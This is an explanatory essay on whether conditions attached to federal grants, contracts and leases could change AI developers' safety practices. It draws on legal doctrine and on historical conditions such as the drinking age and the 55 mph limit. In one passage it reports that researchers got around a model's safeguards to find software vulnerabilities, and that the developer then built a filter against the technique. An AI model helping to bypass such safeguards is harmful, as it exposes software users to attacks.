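# Conditions on federal funding as a way to change AI safety practices

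## What a funding condition is, and the case for using one on AI safety

A funding condition is a requirement that a recipient accepts in exchange for government money or another government benefit. For example, the United States has a drinking age of 21 because Congress decided to withhold a percentage of federal highway money from any state that set a lower one.

The recipient may be a state, a university, a nonprofit or a company. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), lists some conditions that the Supreme Court has upheld. Universities that take federal funds must give military recruiters the same campus access as other recruiters. Libraries that take federal money for internet access must install filtering software. State officials who work on federally funded activities must follow limits on political campaigning.

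Researchers and advocates are asking whether funding conditions could also change AI safety practices, the steps developers take to reduce harm from their models. In the United States, these practices rest largely on developers' own promises. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants Congress to pass such a law, so it has an interest in this account.

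### The power to spend

Congress's authority to attach conditions to funding comes from the Spending Clause in Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution, which lets it raise money to "provide for the common Defence and general Welfare of the United States". In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the Supreme Court held that Congress may spend on subjects that the Constitution gives it no power to regulate directly. In *Helvering v. Davis* (1937), which upheld Social Security pensions, the Court held that judges should accept Congress's view of the general welfare unless it is clearly wrong. Courts still review whether a condition is clearly worded, whether it relates to the purpose of the funding, whether it is coercive and whether it violates constitutional rights.

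*Butler* matters most when the recipient is a state, because Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law but can pay it to do so. Congress could regulate an AI company directly, since the company sells across state lines. The reason to prefer a funding condition for companies is practical, because Congress has not passed a law requiring the safety practices, while federal agencies already sign grants, leases and contracts every day.

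### How the money travels

The form of federal support largely determines who can write the condition. In a formula grant, such as highway funding, Congress sets by statute which governments receive money and how each share is calculated. The agency that sends the payments has little discretion, so a new condition usually has to come from Congress.

In a discretionary grant, the agency chooses the winners, usually through a competition. It first publishes a notice that describes the program, the eligible applicants, the judging criteria and the restrictions that winners must accept. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 such notices that civilian agencies published between 2009 and 2024. They found 407 that concerned AI, and only nine grant programs with judging criteria or conditions specific to AI. One reason is that the White House budget office exempted grants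 from the AI risk rules it wrote for agencies under President Biden, and its replacement rules under President Trump do not cover them either. An agency can rarely add terms after it has made an award, so these gaps are hard to fix later.

A federal loan agreement sets out the loan's conditions, and the government keeps some leverage over the borrower until the debt is paid. By contrast, no agency chooses who receives a tax credit or deduction, and any firm that meets the terms in the statute can claim it on its tax return. Data centers already use these tax breaks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the 45Q credit for carbon storage and 100 percent "bonus depreciation," which lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment at once.

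The government can also attach conditions to leases of federal land. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that these leases require renewable power at every hour of the day.

Finally, the government is a customer, and a purchase contract may be the quickest place to put a condition. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman 2026) describes two ways to do it. An agency can make a safety evaluation a pass/fail requirement for bidders, or it can give extra credit to bidders that have gone through one. Extra credit tends to become a requirement over time. FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, began as guidance from the budget office, became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to the government, and only later entered a statute. Contract terms can also bind companies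 that have no federal contract. A Department of Energy clause on "unbiased AI" applies to subcontractors at every tier, so an AI developer can become subject to federal terms through a customer.

### What the condition reaches

A condition can govern what the recipient does with the money or the recipient's other conduct. Bateyko and Levy give an example of a missing condition on use. In 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras to cut crime in public housing. Some housing officials then used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants, and searched the video for lease violations that would justify evictions. When members of Congress demanded action, the department replied that the officials had broken no rules. It banned automated surveillance in later grants.

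The drinking-age law is much broader than that ban. It has nothing to do with how a state spends its highway money, and it applies to every bar in the state, including those far from any federal road.

For AI, the difference between a condition on use and a condition on conduct is large. If an agency gives a university time on a government supercomputer, a condition on use would require safety tests for the models the university trains on that machine, while a condition on conduct would require them for every model it trains anywhere. The difference is even larger for a leading AI company, which pays for most of its training itself. A condition on the federally supported part alone would miss most of the models that could do serious harm. Safety advocates therefore have reason to want conditions on conduct, though these are also more likely to end up in court.

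### Commands with no money attached

A recipient can lawfully refuse a funding condition and lose only the benefit, but a developer cannot lawfully refuse a direct mandate. ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Senator Mark Warner's proposals of July 2026 include what King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls the first federal mandate for pre-release access to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Either rule would apply even to a developer that had never taken federal money.

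Under preemption, federal law overrides state law, whereas a funding condition lets a state keep its law if it goes without the money. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 pursued both. It directed advisers to seek a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), it also directed the Attorney General to sue states over their AI laws and revived funding restrictions tied to those laws.

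A license is permission that a developer must hold before it acts. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and instead invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before releasing them to other partners.

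Ten days later the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter that worked much like one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

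The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce lifted the Fable 5 controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

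Commerce's order involved no money or other offer that Anthropic could turn down, and the company's only alternative to compliance was to break export law. In 18 days the order produced commitments that a funding condition might have taken a year or more to obtain. But its legal basis was uncertain. Commerce had long advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the underlying technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

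Some observers think the command has already become a licensing system. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as a response to what had happened to Anthropic. The center often criticizes the administration, but the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also calls the Anthropic order the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that by October the administration still had not published its "voluntary" framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

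Earlier in the year, the government had used its buying power against Anthropic's safety limits. The company had refused to loosen contract language that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, the R Street Institute recounts, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A court temporarily blocked both measures, according to Tillipman, but other developers had seen what could happen if they refused. The government chooses the conditions on its money, and it may choose one that requires a developer to remove a safeguard.

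### Whom to ask, and for what

A condition meant to improve AI safety could apply to states, research institutions or companies. A state could agree to pass or enforce a safety law. Universities and nonprofit laboratories depend heavily on federal grants but seldom train the most powerful models. The companies that train those models need grants least.

Four practices are concrete enough to put in an agreement. A developer could test a model for dangerous abilities before release and let government evaluators do the same. It could protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. It could report serious incidents and notify the government before a very large training run.

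*Establishing Special Compute Zones* contains the plainest version of such a bargain for companies. The federal government would speed up permits, clear supply bottlenecks and unlock financing for power plants in regions where firms build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the firms would commit to security strong enough to resist a hostile state. That security is expensive, and the federal help is meant to make up for the disadvantage a firm would face if it bought it alone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists other things a government could offer a cooperative developer, including emergency power, land and physical protection for data centers.

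Subsidies without conditions are a weaker idea. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a mathematical model of developers who compete on performance while spending something on safety. Cheaper compute (the chips, data centers and processing time behind AI models) makes them safer only in some cases, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as compute grows. Even subsidizing the somewhat more careful developer can often do harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says most academics and nonprofits would put subsidized compute to good use, but warns that poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields.

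### The argument in six premises

The case for using funding conditions on AI safety needs all of the following to be true. The sections that follow test these premises.

1. The government has authority to attach the condition. Congress must stay within the Constitution, and an agency also needs delegated authority, the power that Congress has given it.
2. The recipient needs the benefit. Leverage is how much the recipient would lose by refusing, compared with what compliance costs. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A research grant would hardly move a company of that size, though electricity or federal customers might.
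3. The government can write the required conduct down. "Test responsibly" invites argument, while "give evaluators access 30 days before release" does not.
4. Someone other than the recipient can check compliance. Otherwise the government has only self-attestation, the recipient's own statement that it complies.
5. The penalty is believable. Officials must be willing to stop payment, or to take back money already paid (a clawback), even from a supplier they rely on.
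6. Evasion costs the recipient more than compliance. A company might move the work to a subsidiary outside the agreement, or comply on paper only.

The last three premises depend on one another, as an example shows. Suppose a benefit is worth $300 million to a company, real compliance costs $100 million, and faking it costs $10 million. If the government catches cheats 5 percent of the time and then takes back the whole benefit, faking costs the company $25 million on average, so it fakes. At a 40 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of faking rises to $130 million, and real compliance becomes cheaper. This assumes the government always collects from the cheats it catches. Bateyko and Levy note that federal agencies can recover grant money from recipients who stray from a grant's goals but rarely do.

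## What earlier conditions changed: drinking age, speed limits, helmets and schools

A legislature can satisfy a funding condition by passing a law that nobody enforces, so whether recipients adopted the required rule and whether people then behaved differently are separate questions. Four federal conditions give evidence on both: a drinking age of 21, a 55 mph speed limit, motorcycle helmets and the desegregation of southern schools.

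### The drinking age

When Prohibition ended in 1933, the states set their own drinking ages, and most chose 21. Between 1970 and 1976, 30 states lowered theirs to 18. Researchers soon linked the change to more crashes among young drivers, and in July 1984 Congress passed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act. Starting in October 1986, a state that let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public would lose 5 percent of certain highway funds in the first year and 10 percent in each later year.

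According to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, a review of research on teenage drinking, 25 states had a drinking age of 21 in 1984 and every state did by 1988. Many states complied unwillingly. Some sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the federal drinking-age act in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), partly because it considered the funding at stake fairly small. *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (Miron and Tetelbaum, 2009) lists seven states that raised the age but added a clause to reverse the change if the courts struck down the act. Texas and Kansas also arranged for the old drinking age to return once the federal penalties expired. South Dakota held out until April 1988 and Wyoming until July.

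The federal drinking-age act penalized states where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public, but it did not require states to ban sales to them. So Louisiana's 1986 law punished young buyers and set no penalty for the shops and bars that sold to them. The Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Manuel v. State of Louisiana* (1996) calls that law "practically unenforceable" and notes that the state had received its full highway money since the law took effect in March 1987. Louisiana began to punish sellers only in 1995, and the court pointed out that the state could have kept its money without doing so.

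Retailers and young customers then challenged the stricter law as age discrimination under the state constitution. The court at first agreed, holding that keeping federal money could not by itself justify the restriction. It reversed itself on rehearing later that year.

Most researchers have concluded that the higher drinking age saves lives. *Preventing Impaired Driving* counts 29 studies since the early 1980s, of which 20 found significant drops in crashes and deaths among people under 21. Alcohol-related crashes in that age group fell by an average of 16 percent, according to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*. The federal highway safety agency credited the drinking age of 21 with saving 21,887 lives through 2002.

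These figures mix states that raised the age on their own initiative with states that did so for federal money, so they are weak evidence of what the condition achieved. *Raising the alcohol purchase age*, an analysis of 26 states, estimated that the higher age cut young drivers' involvement in fatal nighttime crashes by 13 percent. But its data run from 1975 to 1984, so nearly all of those states had raised the age before Congress applied any pressure.

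Miron, an economist, and Tetelbaum, then a law student, tried to separate the two groups. Using federal records of fatal crashes from 1976 to 2005, they measured how the death rate of 18- to 20-year-olds changed within a state when its drinking age changed. They controlled for lasting differences between states, each state's own trend, anything that affected the whole country in a given year, income, unemployment, seat-belt laws and miles driven. Across all states, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8 percent fewer deaths.

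They then looked only at states that had raised the age after 1984, and the reduction shrank to less than 1 percent. When they included every state except the four earliest to act (Michigan, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey), the reduction was about 3.5 percent and no longer statistically significant. In the early states, deaths fell by about 17 percent in the year of the change, but over the next two years the reduction was only about 5 percent, which could have been chance.

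A survey of high school seniors showed a similar pattern. In states that acted early, a drinking age of 18 was associated with clearly more teenage drinking than an age of 21. In states that acted later, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the states that raised the drinking age early may have done so because their residents were angry about drunk driving. Those states might have enforced the new age more strictly or passed other safety measures with it. A legislature that raised the age only to protect its highway money had less reason to do either.

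Their result is weaker than it first appears. The margin of error for the late states runs from roughly 8 percent fewer deaths to 6 percent more, which includes effects as large as the national average. They also disclose that at least one of them thinks the federal act violates states' rights whether or not it saves lives.

Two years later, two other economists, Carpenter and Dobkin, reached a different view of the drinking age in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (2011). They studied what happened when states changed their drinking ages in the 1970s and 1980s, and compared death rates just before and just after people turn 21 (summarized in Conversable Economist, *The case against reducing the drinking age*, 2011). Both kinds of evidence suggested that a return to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 21. By comparison, traffic deaths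 among 18- to 20-year-olds averaged about 43 per 100,000 a year in Miron and Tetelbaum's data.

The birthday comparison includes the states that Congress had to push, because every state now has a drinking age of 21. If deaths jump at 21 across the country, the limit must be holding back some drinking in those states too. Miron and Tetelbaum had already objected to an earlier version of this method, arguing that deaths might jump at whatever age young people gained access to alcohol, and that other changes in people's lives around 21 might explain some of the rise.

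The two pairs of researchers were partly answering different questions. Carpenter and Dobkin make a good case that a drinking age of 21 saves lives. Miron and Tetelbaum give reason to doubt that the states that needed federal pressure benefited as much as those that did not. Enforcement would help explain the difference. Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar (1996), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, strongly support the higher age, yet report that minors could still get alcohol easily from many sources.

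Congress used the same method for drunk driving in 2000. It decided to withhold a share of certain highway funds from states without a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 percent, starting at 2 percent in 2004 and rising to 8 percent by 2007. Every state had passed the limit by mid-2004.

### The 55 mph speed limit

The national speed limit began as a way to save fuel. After Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973, President Nixon asked governors to set limits of 50 mph. Within three weeks 17 states had lowered their limits to some extent. On January 2, 1974, he signed a law that barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving any federally aided highway project in a state with a limit above 55 mph. All 50 states had complied by March 3.

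The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in 1977. Its report, *Is It Achievable?*, shows that drivers' behavior changed as well as the law. The average speed on main roads fell from 60.3 mph in 1973 to 55.3 mph in 1974, then rose to 55.8 mph by 1976. Traffic deaths fell about 16 percent, from 55,096 in 1973 to 46,049 in 1974, and stayed well below the 1973 level for the next two years.

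The speed limit was only one cause of that drop. Fuel was scarce, so people drove less, especially at night and on weekends, when crashes are deadlier. The National Safety Council and an association of state highway officials each credited slower and more uniform speeds with a little under half of the improvement. If they were right, lower speeds saved more than 4,000 lives in 1974. The condition was also unusually easy to obey because it arrived during an emergency, when many drivers already wanted to save fuel.

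Drivers soon lost interest in the 55 mph limit. In 14 states, at least three-quarters of vehicles on rural interstates exceeded it in 1975. GAO concluded that motorists did not think the savings were worth the inconvenience, and police faced so many speeders that they could ticket only the worst.

The federal government had little power to make states enforce the speed limit more strictly. From 1975, each state also had to certify every year that it was enforcing the limit, or lose approval for all its federally aided highway construction projects. State officials resented this penalty but doubted that Washington would ever use one so large. GAO warned that using it "could be counterproductive to the basic intent of the law" and urged Congress to replace the all-or-nothing threat with incentives or penalties that varied with what each state did and how fast its drivers went.

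In 1978 Congress adopted a numerical test of compliance with the 55 mph speed limit. By the 1980s, a state could lose up to 10 percent of several highway funds if more than half of the drivers on its 55 mph roads broke the limit. States had to measure speeds on a random sample of those roads, and they could adjust the figures for speedometer and sampling errors.

GAO's *Highway Safety* (1988) reports that most of the dozens of monitoring sites the auditors visited in six states followed the rules. But one in Maryland stood between two traffic lights, where a driver could hardly reach 55 mph if either was red. One in New York was in a residential neighborhood with posted speeds of 30 mph or less and had a 55 mph sign hidden behind a tree. Federal officials had thrown out data from Vermont and Maine after catching state police there parking patrol cars at the sites while the equipment was recording.

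The larger changes in how states measured speeds were within the rules. A federal revision in 1980 let states record speeds around the clock, including in heavy traffic and bad weather, which lowered the average. Several sites in Maine kept recording fast traffic, so the state, with federal approval, drew a new random sample that happened to leave them out. Maryland also drew a new sample, moving 10 sites to reflect congestion and hills, and returned to compliance.

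In 1984, Maryland police wrote about 170 speeding tickets per mile of 55 mph road, compared with a national average of 14. The state still failed the test, and the Department of Transportation set aside more than $5.5 million of its highway money until it complied. GAO heard that one state had raised the limit on its slower secondary roads to 55 mph. This would have added slow traffic to the sample, improving the state's score while making the roads more dangerous.

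Vermont was an exception, returning to compliance by issuing more tickets with heavier penalties and running a publicity campaign with its governor. But across the six states, GAO found little connection between ticketing and compliance, and none between compliance and safety. Idaho had the smallest share of speeders on its rural interstates but the second-highest rate of fatal accidents, while Maine had the second-largest share of speeders and the lowest fatal accident rate.

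One reason was that the test counted a driver at 56 mph the same as a driver at 75 mph. In 1984 the National Academy of Sciences had proposed a points system in which each percentage point of drivers going 55 to 59 mph would count for 1 point, 60 to 64 mph for 5, and 65 mph or more for 10. A state might fail at 300 points. A state where every driver went 57 mph would score 100 and pass, although it failed the existing test. A state where two-thirds of drivers obeyed the limit and one-third went 65 mph or more would score about 330 and fail, although it passed the existing test.

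GAO recommended that the department study a weighting of this kind. The department agreed that the test was badly flawed but replied that a better formula would only lead states to adopt "new stratagems". After ten years of measurement, it wanted Congress to drop the test and go back to accepting a certificate signed by each state's governor.

Twelve states had faced penalties under the speed test by 1988. The losses could be small, such as Arizona's $510,000. Montana kept the required 55 mph signs but charged daytime speeders only $5, for wasting energy. Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph in 1987, and 39 had done so by the time of GAO's report. Those roads no longer counted in the speed test, which made compliance easier even though traffic was faster. Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, and Montana went back to having no numerical daytime limit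 for cars.

### Motorcycle helmets

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government withhold highway money from states that did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets. By 1975, 47 states had helmet laws. When the Department of Transportation moved to penalize the other three, those states and motorcyclists' groups appealed to Congress, which removed the penalty in 1976.

Within about four years, roughly half the states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to young riders. According to federal crash records, motorcyclist deaths rose around 60 percent, from about 3,200 in 1975 to about 5,100 in 1980, while motorcycle registrations rose only about 15 percent. Newer riders or faster motorcycles may have caused some of the extra deaths. But helmet laws are unusually easy to enforce, because police can see whether a rider is wearing a helmet, so repealing them was likely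 to change what riders did.

The legislatures that repealed their helmet laws had evidently kept them for the federal money, just as Texas and Kansas later raised their drinking ages for it. Helmet laws lost their federal support within ten years, before most states had come to see them as their own policy.

### Southern schools

The strongest evidence that a funding condition changed behavior comes from schools in the American South. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, fewer than 1 percent of Black students in the average southern district attended school with any white students. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then made nondiscrimination a condition of federal funding. The next year Congress created Title I, a large program of grants based on the number of poor children in each district, so a district that stayed segregated now had much more federal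 money to lose.

By 1966, about 18 percent of Black students in the average southern district attended desegregated schools. The federal money was one possible cause. The Civil Rights Act had also made lawsuits against segregated districts more likely, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had given Black residents more political power.

*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) found a way to isolate the effect of the money on desegregation. Title I paid a district for each poor child, at a rate equal to half of what its state had been spending per pupil. Otherwise identical districts in different states could therefore lose different sums by refusing to desegregate. If a third of the children in each district were poor, a district in a state that spent $2,000 per pupil would lose about $333 per pupil, while one in a state that spent $1,200 would lose $200.

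The researchers collected records on 916 districts in ten states of the former Confederacy. They tested whether poor districts desegregated more, relative to richer districts in the same state, in states where the formula paid poor districts more. White families leaving a district could have distorted the result, because a smaller enrollment raises the grant per pupil, so the researchers used enrollment from before the program. As a check, they looked at 1964, before the grants existed, and found that districts that would later have more money at stake were no further ahead in desegregating.

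Most districts in the study could meet the 1966 federal guidelines with fewer than 10 percent of their Black students in desegregated schools. Cascio and colleagues defined "token" desegregation as less than 2 percent. They found that every additional $100 per pupil at stake, in 2007 dollars, lowered the chance that a district stayed at the token level by about 8 percentage points and raised the chance that it had between 2 and 6 percent by about 13 points. The money had no measurable effect on the chance of reaching any higher level, so districts apparently did just enough to qualify for it.

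From the same figures, the researchers estimated that the average district would have required about $1,200 per pupil to take this small step beyond token desegregation. That was 72 percent of what southern districts spent on each pupil at the time, and the average Title I grant was only $277. The grants nonetheless explain about 36 percent of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966. They also appear to have led districts to put Black and white teachers in the same schools, though the evidence for this is less certain.

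Districts and states found ways around this condition too. A district under a court's desegregation order automatically counted as compliant, and judges often ordered very little. The federal appeals court for the region complained in 1966 that many of the schools that had sought refuge in the courts "had not moved an inch toward desegregation". The median district under court order had 2.5 percent of its Black students in desegregated schools, compared with 5.6 percent in the median district not under court order. In Alabama, Governor George Wallace pressed districts to defy the rules and offered state money to replace the grants they lost.

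The government did impose its penalty, however, and by 1966 it had delayed or ended payments to more than 20 percent of southern districts. Enforcement was uneven: in South Carolina, where the records are most complete, only about 28 percent of the districts that seemed to break the rules had their payments delayed. But school boards could still see neighboring districts losing money.

The condition also made court orders less likely. Each additional $100 at stake in 1966 lowered a district's chance of being under a court order by about 7 percentage points that year and 10 points in 1970. By 1972 the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. The Nixon administration had stopped withholding funds in 1969, and in 1971 the Supreme Court approved busing to integrate schools.

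Court orders produced much more desegregation after 1968 than the grants had by 1966, but judges took their standards partly from the grant conditions. The appeals court praised the federal guidelines in 1966, and the Supreme Court borrowed from them in 1968 when it required school boards to abolish separate systems. Cascio and colleagues measured only the effect of having more money at stake in 1966, so their figures leave out the conditions' influence on the courts and any effect that did not depend on the size of the grant.

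### Why some conditions changed conduct

Getting states to change their laws was relatively easy. A threat to 5 or 10 percent of certain highway funds was enough to raise the drinking age, because the change put very little burden on legislatures. The burden fell on bar owners and young drinkers, and on the police if they enforced the law. The number of states that adopt a required law is therefore weak evidence of whether a condition works.

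The school condition had an advantage because school boards, which received the funding, decided which children attended which school and could make the required change themselves. A state can only influence drivers, and in 1984 there was one patrol officer for every 190 miles of 55 mph road. An AI developer is more like a school board, since it runs its own safety tests and guards its own model weights. A state that passes an AI safety law to win a grant would be more like Louisiana with its drinking age, because the law's effect would depend on whether the state enforced it against developers.

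Recipients also did what the condition measured, and seldom more. Louisiana banned the purchases that the federal act mentioned but not the sales. The government punished Maryland while its police were writing tickets at 12 times the national rate, and the state escaped punishment after it moved its monitoring sites. Southern school districts desegregated just beyond the token level. In each case the wording of the condition determined what the government got, so a vague or badly chosen test for AI safety would probably lead recipients to do the minimum needed to pass.

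The size of the penalty mattered less than whether federal officials would impose it. State officials did not expect to lose all their highway money over a speed limit. The deductions for the drinking age were much smaller, but they were automatic, so nobody had to decide to punish a particular state. The school penalty was large, and the government showed it would impose it. A penalty can also be too unpopular to survive its first use, as the helmet penalty was.

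Most of these changes lasted only as long as the pressure did. States repealed their helmet laws once the penalty ended, and they raised their speed limits as soon as Congress allowed it. The drinking age has stayed at 21, and the penalty for lowering it is still in force. The main exception is desegregation, which continued after the government stopped withholding money in 1969. By then the courts had adopted much of the standard and could enforce it without relying on grants.

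## Clear terms and consent: whom a condition binds

The wording of a funding condition affects both what recipients do and whether the government can enforce the condition. Courts treat a condition much like a contract term. They ask whether the recipient could tell what it was agreeing to, and whether the person facing a penalty agreed to it.

### Why courts borrow from contract law

When Congress regulates interstate commerce, its rules bind everyone they cover. The Spending Clause gives it no such power, so a funding condition binds a recipient only because the recipient accepted it. The Supreme Court's *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) traces this idea to the Cumberland Road, the first major federal highway. In the 1830s the federal government began handing the road over to the states. Ohio received its part on condition that it charge no tolls on wagons carrying federal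 property. In 1845 the Court settled a dispute over the exemption by asking what the two governments had expected when they made the deal.

Two rules of contract law carry over to funding conditions. A court will not enforce a contract that one side signed under duress, nor a condition that a state was coerced into accepting. A court also reads an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and here that becomes the rule of clear notice.

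The comparison with contracts only limits the government, so a recipient's consent cannot make a condition valid if it violates another constitutional rule. A recipient can always give up the funding, as Grove City College did when it withdrew from the federal programs after losing a 1984 case over federal rules against sex discrimination.

### What the *Pennhurst* statute lacked

The leading case on clear notice is the Supreme Court's *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Pennhurst was a Pennsylvania institution that housed about 1,200 people with intellectual disabilities. Terri Lee Halderman, a resident, sued in 1974 on behalf of all the residents. The trial court found that staff often physically abused or drugged residents, and that some residents had lost skills while living there.

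The appeals court ruled for the residents under a 1975 law that gave states grants for the care of people with developmental disabilities. Congress's "findings" in one section of the law included that such people "have a right to appropriate treatment" in the setting "least restrictive of the person's personal liberty". The court held that residents could enforce these rights and told the trial court to favor moving them into smaller community homes.

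The Supreme Court reversed because the section had almost none of the features of a funding condition. Nothing in it made the money depend on compliance, although other sections of the same law imposed duties "as a condition" of assistance. The federal department that ran the program had never treated the findings as binding, and it could not withhold grants from a state that ignored them because House and Senate negotiators had dropped a proposal to allow it. Pennsylvania's 1976 grant was about $1.6 million, far too little to pay for the care in question, and the justices did not believe that Congress would impose so large a duty for so small a sum without saying so plainly.

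The duty was also so vague that a state could hardly know in advance what "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" setting would require or cost. The Court therefore held that Congress must state a condition "unambiguously", so that states can make an informed choice, and may not surprise them with new conditions after they have taken the money.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He thought Congress had meant to do more than write "politically self-serving but essentially meaningless language" about what disabled people deserve. The law's title, which included the words "Bill of Rights", gave his view some support, but under *Pennhurst* the title and findings were not enough. An AI funding law that listed "a right to safe AI" among its findings but attached no condition to the money would probably fail in the same way.

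### Notice of the penalty

Recipients need clear notice of penalties as well as duties. The usual penalty for breaking a condition is that the government stops paying. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency may also, depending on the program's rules, give the recipient time to correct the violation, recover money already paid, or bar the recipient from future awards. Other penalties require clear advance warning.

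The Supreme Court applied this strictly in a 2006 special education case. Congress had allowed people who won disputes with school districts to recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". The winning parents also wanted their expert's fees, which were included according to the official report on the bill. The Court refused because it concluded that a state official reading the statute while deciding whether to take the money would not have expected to pay for experts.

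In 2011 the Supreme Court held that a law allowing "appropriate relief against a government" was too vague to make Texas pay damages to a prisoner. States have special protection from lawsuits, so part of that result applies only to them. But the basic rule that terms must be clear also protects private recipients, including universities and companies.

### Whether a regulation can cure a vague statute

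Congress often leaves the details of a program to an agency, and courts disagree about whether the agency's rules can clarify a condition that the statute leaves unclear. The best test so far came from the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, which gave states nearly $200 billion to recover from the pandemic. States had to agree not to use the money to "directly or indirectly offset" a reduction in their tax revenue.

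Congress did not define an indirect offset or set a baseline for measuring a reduction. Suppose a state collected $10 billion last year and expected $10.6 billion this year, then cuts its income tax and collects $10.2 billion. Its revenue is below the forecast but above last year's. Suppose it also uses federal money for a health program that it would otherwise have paid for itself. Whether the state has broken the condition depends on which baseline applies and whether the health spending counts as an indirect offset.

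The Treasury Department issued regulations to make those choices. Between 2022 and 2024, three federal appeals courts nonetheless ruled that the condition was too unclear to enforce, and each took a different view of the regulations:

- The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a regulation cannot repair an ambiguous statute. Judge Elrod (2024) wrote that Congress itself must "cut a clear deal with the states".
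- The Eleventh Circuit (2023), which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, accepted that regulations can sometimes fill gaps. But the statute must first contain a condition that a state can make out, and this one did not.
- The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, emphasized the subject. Taxation is central to a state's independence, so Congress had to settle the terms itself.

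The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In 2005 it held that a school board had notice that it could not retaliate against people who reported sex discrimination, partly because a regulation had said so for nearly 30 years. But that case concerned a law older than *Pennhurst*. In *Medina* the Court wrote that its decisions had never suggested that anything less than clear statutory language could give states the required notice. That remark appears in a footnote about the government's legal briefs, so lower courts may not read it as ruling out regulations.

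The dispute matters for AI because safety tests change faster than statutes. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, Congress could require states to have an outside evaluator test certain AI systems, and could let an agency update the list of tests. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a state could argue that any important detail found only in the agency's list does not bind it. The problem is smaller for a company that signs an individual award, because the award document can include the test and the company can read it before signing. The agency would still need delegated authority to add the term.

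### People who never agreed

Even a clear condition binds only those who accept it, as Damon Landor's case shows. Landor, a Rastafarian, had for almost 20 years kept a vow not to cut his hair when he served a short sentence in Louisiana in 2020. The first two facilities that held him respected the vow. When officials moved him to a third with three weeks left to serve, he gave the intake guard a copy of a federal appeals court decision requiring Louisiana's prisons to let Rastafarians keep their hair. By his account, the guard threw it in the trash, and two guards then handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head.

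Under a federal law passed in 2000, prisons that take federal money must not substantially burden prisoners' religious practice without a compelling reason, and prisoners may sue over violations. Landor could not win damages from the state because of the 2011 decision about Texas, and a court order to respect his vow could not help him once he had left prison. So he sued the officers personally.

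The Supreme Court ended that suit on June 23, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 3 in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety*. Louisiana's corrections department had agreed to the condition, but the officers had made no agreement with the federal government, so Congress could not use the Spending Clause to make them personally liable. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, compared the suit to suing someone for breach of a contract they never signed.

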